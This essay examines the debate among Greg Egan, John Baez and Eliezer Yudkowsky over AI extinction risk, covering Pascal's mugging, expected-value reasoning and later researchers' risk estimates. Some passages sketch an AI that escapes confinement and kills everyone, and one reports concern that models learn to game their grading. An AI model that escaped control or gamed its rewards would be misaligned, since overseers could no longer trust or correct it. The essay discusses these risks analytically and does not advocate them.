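Egan thought Baez had been far too generous. He wrote in the comments that Yudkowsky and Bostrom "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios", then adjust the figures until working on their "pet projects", or donating to them, beats doing anything else. He added that some people apparently found this irresistible when combined with the flattering idea of "saving the universe". He called their attempt to tell rational altruists what to do with their time and money "just laughable", and regretted that Baez had given it so much attention.

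In a second comment, Egan wrote that all of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI were appeals to intuition, "as indeed are the counter-arguments", so nobody should expect to settle the matter soon. He didn't mind Yudkowsky living by his own hunches, but saw no reason to accept Yudkowsky's "land-grabs" on words like "rationality" and "altruism" merely because nobody could prove his probabilities wrong. Egan added that there was an almost limitless supply of people who thought that their ideas were of Earth-shattering importance, and that everyone else must either follow them or spend a lifetime refuting them.

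Egan noted with relief that Baez showed no sign of selling a kidney to pay for research on Friendly AI. He said he would go back to his day job until he had time to help refugees again, contribute to Baez's Azimuth Project, or take up some other "Rare Disease for Cute Kitten" cause. He added that the fate of the universe "conspicuously does not hinge" on any of these causes.

The two comments don't fit together well. If both sides are relying on intuition, so is Egan when he calls the scenarios immensely unlikely. He had given reasons elsewhere for doubting superintelligence, but he can't base a confident estimate on them and also say that nobody has anything better than a hunch. His complaint about the burden of proof is stronger, because people who want others to abandon their work for a new cause need to offer more than the fact that nobody can refute them.

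A LessWrong member wrote to ask Egan what he would do with $100,000 that he had to give to charity. Egan said he would spend a week or two looking into tropical medicine research to see whether a project could make good use of that amount. If not, he would give it to Médecins Sans Frontières, which he already supported on a smaller scale. He did not believe there was an "existential threat" from AI. He expected AI research to bring some benefits in the long run, but thought $100,000 would have a negligible effect on their size or timing.

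Baez also favoured Médecins Sans Frontières. In an answer quoted in *People neglect small probability events*, he conceded that some other organisation, perhaps even the Singularity Institute, might do more good on average with the $100,000. But it would take him a while to find one he trusted, and he hadn't done the work. If the rules allowed it, he'd rather put the money into his retirement account, and he wouldn't feel guilty.

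### A billion to one

Suppose one charity is certain to save a million lives, and another has one chance in a billion of saving 10^16 (ten thousand trillion). That is how many people will live if the Earth supports a billion people at a time for the next billion years and each lives for a century. A billionth of 10^16 is 10 million, so the second charity's expected value is ten times the first's, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

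Baez agreed with Egan that multiplying a very large benefit by a very small probability was "a highly unstable way to make decisions".

| Chance of saving 10^16 lives | Expected lives saved | Compared with a certain million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 100 times as many |
| 1 in a billion | 10 million | 10 times as many |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 million | The same |
| 1 in a trillion | 10,000 | A hundredth as many |

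Nobody has the experience to tell one chance in a billion from one in a trillion, yet the two lead to opposite recommendations. It is also hard to know whether a project would help at all. If the second charity had one chance in a billion of saving everyone and 1.1 chances in a billion of causing the disaster by mistake, its expected result would be the loss of a million lives.

Baez added that averages matter most to someone who makes the same small bet over and over. A person would have to take the one-in-a-billion gamble about 700 million times to have an even chance of winning once. He thought someone with only one life could sensibly be more cautious.

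Several LessWrong members told him that he had misunderstood the theory. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of a quantity economists call utility. Utility need not be proportional to the number of lives saved. If it rises with the square root, saving a million lives is worth 1,000 units and saving 10^16 lives is worth 100 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 lives is then worth only 0.1 units, far less than saving a million for certain.

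The critics were therefore right about the theory, but the theory doesn't force anyone to take the gamble. Refusing the gamble on the square-root scale, however, means accepting that saving a second million people is worth less than half as much as saving the first, which is strange if the second million have just as much to lose. A participant in *People neglect small probability events* raised this objection to a member who wanted to discount large benefits. If what matters is that people live, and not who saved them, the value of one more life should hardly depend on how many others the same donor has saved, because the world already contains billions of lives.

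Baez answered that the theorem assumes someone can list and rank the options, which nobody can do when choosing a new career. That is true, but he still needed some way to choose one.

Most people seem to ignore very small chances. The same discussion quotes a post in which Hanson described an experiment based on a puzzle from 1713. In the puzzle, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the average prize, so the average is infinite, though hardly anybody would pay much to play. The experimenters offered people versions with a limit on the prize, and found that raising the limit above 16 euros, which involved chances smaller than one in sixteen, did not change what people would pay. Hanson suspected that this was a bad sign for efforts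 to prevent human extinction.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had described the worst case of this kind of reasoning in the post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an immense number of people unless the victim gives him five dollars. The victim doesn't believe him but can't be certain that he is lying.

The stranger can overcome any ordinary amount of doubt by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky used a notation in which each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 takes only one more symbol to write, but it is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Standard mathematical versions of Occam's razor make a claim less probable the longer its shortest description is, so adding an arrow makes the threat slightly less probable but vastly worse. Anyone who decides by simply multiplying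 the probability by the harm will therefore hand over the money.

Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), made this into a dialogue in which the philosopher Blaise Pascal gives up his wallet in return for a promise of magic. The problem doesn't depend on an infinite reward like the one in Pascal's own argument for believing in God, because the mugger claims only "strictly finite" powers. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic too. A stranger in a pub tries to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, using only plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

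The mugger chooses his figures to get the answer he wants, which is what Egan accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of doing. However, *A response to Matthews on AI risk* points out that Yudkowsky offered the case as an unsolved puzzle about reasoning and didn't recommend paying. Some of the Institute's supporters were less careful. GiveWell's interviewer told the Institute's staff that people had urged him to back the project even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He said, "I see that as a Pascal's Mugging and don't accept it."

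One way out is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold, but concedes that any threshold will be a bit arbitrary. A carelessly chosen one would also lead to bad decisions. The chance of dying on one short car journey is well under one in a million, so a driver who ignored all such chances would never wear a seat belt. Yet an American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is around one in a hundred. Small chances deserve attention when they add up to a large one, and the chances the mugger offers never do.

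### "Easily larger than 10%"

Yudkowsky replied to Egan on Azimuth that he didn't think the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were small, and put them at "easily larger than 10%". If someone could show that the chance was under about 1 per cent, he said, he would set AI aside until people had dealt with every more realistic danger. Even then, he wouldn't turn to global warming, because he thought other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology, would come first.

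In *People neglect small probability events*, he said he kept telling people at the Institute never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing". He thought this reply sounded like an attempt to shut down debate about the probability, and like something people say to defend a weak argument.

This is consistent with what he had told Baez about tiny probabilities, because the two statements concern different chances. He thought the chance that AI destroys humanity was large, but the chance that a particular person's work prevents it is tiny for nearly everyone. Egan's mistake was understandable, since the interview passage didn't make this distinction clear.

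Readers on LessWrong wanted to see the calculation behind the 10 per cent. One reader would have welcomed figures supporting even 1 per cent, and a date. Yudkowsky had told Baez that he had no logical way of knowing the timescale, and he considered it a sin to put exact probabilities on such subjects. This reluctance doesn't fit well with Egan's picture of a man adjusting his figures, but it also left readers with little to check.

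A member tried to supply the missing steps: people write a self-modifying program with human-level intelligence, it improves until they can't predict it, it escapes any confinement, and it then has the power to kill everyone. The member found it hard to see how anyone could rationally put the total probability below 12 per cent, provided civilisation lasted long enough for people to write the program.

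Others have used the same method to reach a low number. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger who divided the route to disaster into five stages and multiplied their probabilities. If each stage has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is about a third, and at 50 per cent each it is 3 per cent, as with the billionaire Churchland's hope of immortality. Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". Optimists and pessimists can get the answer they want equally easily by making moderate changes to five guesses.

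Another reader asked whether Egan understood how a small chance every year could become near certainty. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster over a century is about 63 per cent, because the chance of avoiding it every year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. This argument helps only if the yearly chance is already appreciable. A yearly chance of one in a billion comes to only about one in ten million over a century.

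The calculation also assumes that the years are independent, and for AI they probably aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that such a machine is impossible, and that if it is possible, the risk is 2 per cent a year. The risk in the first year is still 1 per cent, but the total over a century is 43 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent.

People can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number, either. A homeowner who won't spend $100 to prevent a $10,000 loss is acting as though the chance of the loss is below 1 per cent, at least if the money has no better use. It is harder to infer a donor's estimate of a risk from a choice of charity, because the money usually has other uses. Egan's preference for Médecins Sans Frontières implied that he expected it to do more good with the money, but he could have made the same choice even if he thought the danger from AI was considerable.

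### What one donation can change

A donor needs to know how much the money would reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and $10 billion of research would reduce it to 9 per cent. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive now, that would save 80 million lives on average, or one for every $125. Egan's $100,000 would be a hundred-thousandth of the total, so its share of the reduction would be a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction, saving 800 lives on average. A very good health charity might save about 20 lives with the same money.

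If the $10 billion reduced the risk only from 10 to 9.99 per cent, the donor's share would be 8 lives, and the health charity would be the better choice. Both donors agree about the danger and disagree only about the research. Counting trillions of future people would make the research look better in both cases, but it would not be evidence that the research works.

If each donation lowers the risk by one chance in ten million, a hundred thousand donations would together lower it by one percentage point, just as the small risks of many short drives add up to a real danger. The mugger's offer may sound similar, but no number of payments would produce a result that anyone should expect to see.

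In 2011 the weakest part of the case for donating was the claim that the money would reduce the risk. Egan could have made a large difference to the Institute's budget, since the sum he had available to give was about 15 per cent of what it had spent the year before. It was much less clear that a larger budget would have made anyone safer, because the Institute did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI.

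His joke about the kidney also touched on a worry among LessWrong members. One feared, in the post *What To Do*, that accepting the case for Friendly AI would mean giving up everything else they valued. Another replied that people already face the same kind of demand, because they have the chance to save thousands of lives through medical aid in poor countries. People who take that demand seriously generally find a balance, and still have families and read books.

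### More recent estimates

Estimates far above one in a billion are now common among people who build AI. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the question specified that people had been unable to control the machines, the median was 10 per cent, even though a disaster with a specified cause can't be more likely than the disaster from any cause. Different researchers answered different versions, but the result suggests that many of the numbers are loose impressions. Only about 15 per cent of those contacted took part, and Grace had once been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute.

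More recent statements from safety researchers are starker. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Two months later Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports that Christiano is worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning can't be combined with Hubinger's estimate, because a takeover need not kill everyone and "high" is not a percentage.

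Yudkowsky has moved further still, writing in a *Time* article that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes the article and objects that experts who share a belief may share biases too, and that counting them is no substitute for evidence. That's a fair warning, especially as people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of preventing one. But Hubinger and Christiano know how companies train these systems, so their alarm deserves more weight than the opinion of someone like Churchland, who had only heard about the project.

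The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is only partly convinced. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that name, he considers a scenario in which an AI builds robot factories and releases tiny machines that consume the Earth's surface within days. He writes that "a large part of me still screams out" that there must be practical bottlenecks the story leaves out. Baez has other concerns. In Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), he regretted forgetting to say that AI wastes a lot of energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that oligarchs are using it to extract money from everyone.

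### Egan's objection at 10 per cent

If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the argument no longer depends on trillions of people who don't exist yet. Over a decade, that is about 1 per cent a year, which for a healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country is several times the yearly risk of dying from everything else. Someone who cares only about their own life, or their children's, has reason to worry, and Egan's remark about the vanity of saving the universe doesn't apply to them.

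Egan could still object that the 10 per cent is a hunch. He would be largely right, since there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence to check it against. But his own "immensely unlikely" is also a hunch, and it has to be far more accurate to justify ignoring the problem. If Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the risk is still about 1 per cent, or an expected 80 million deaths among people now alive. Governments spend heavily on preventing much smaller disasters. By the rule Yudkowsky gave on Azimuth, he would have moved on to other dangers if the risk were below roughly 1 per cent.

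Egan's objection to being told where to send his money is more convincing. A 10 per cent risk is a strong reason to look for ways to reduce it, but any organisation that asks for $100,000 still has to explain how it would spend the money and why that would help.
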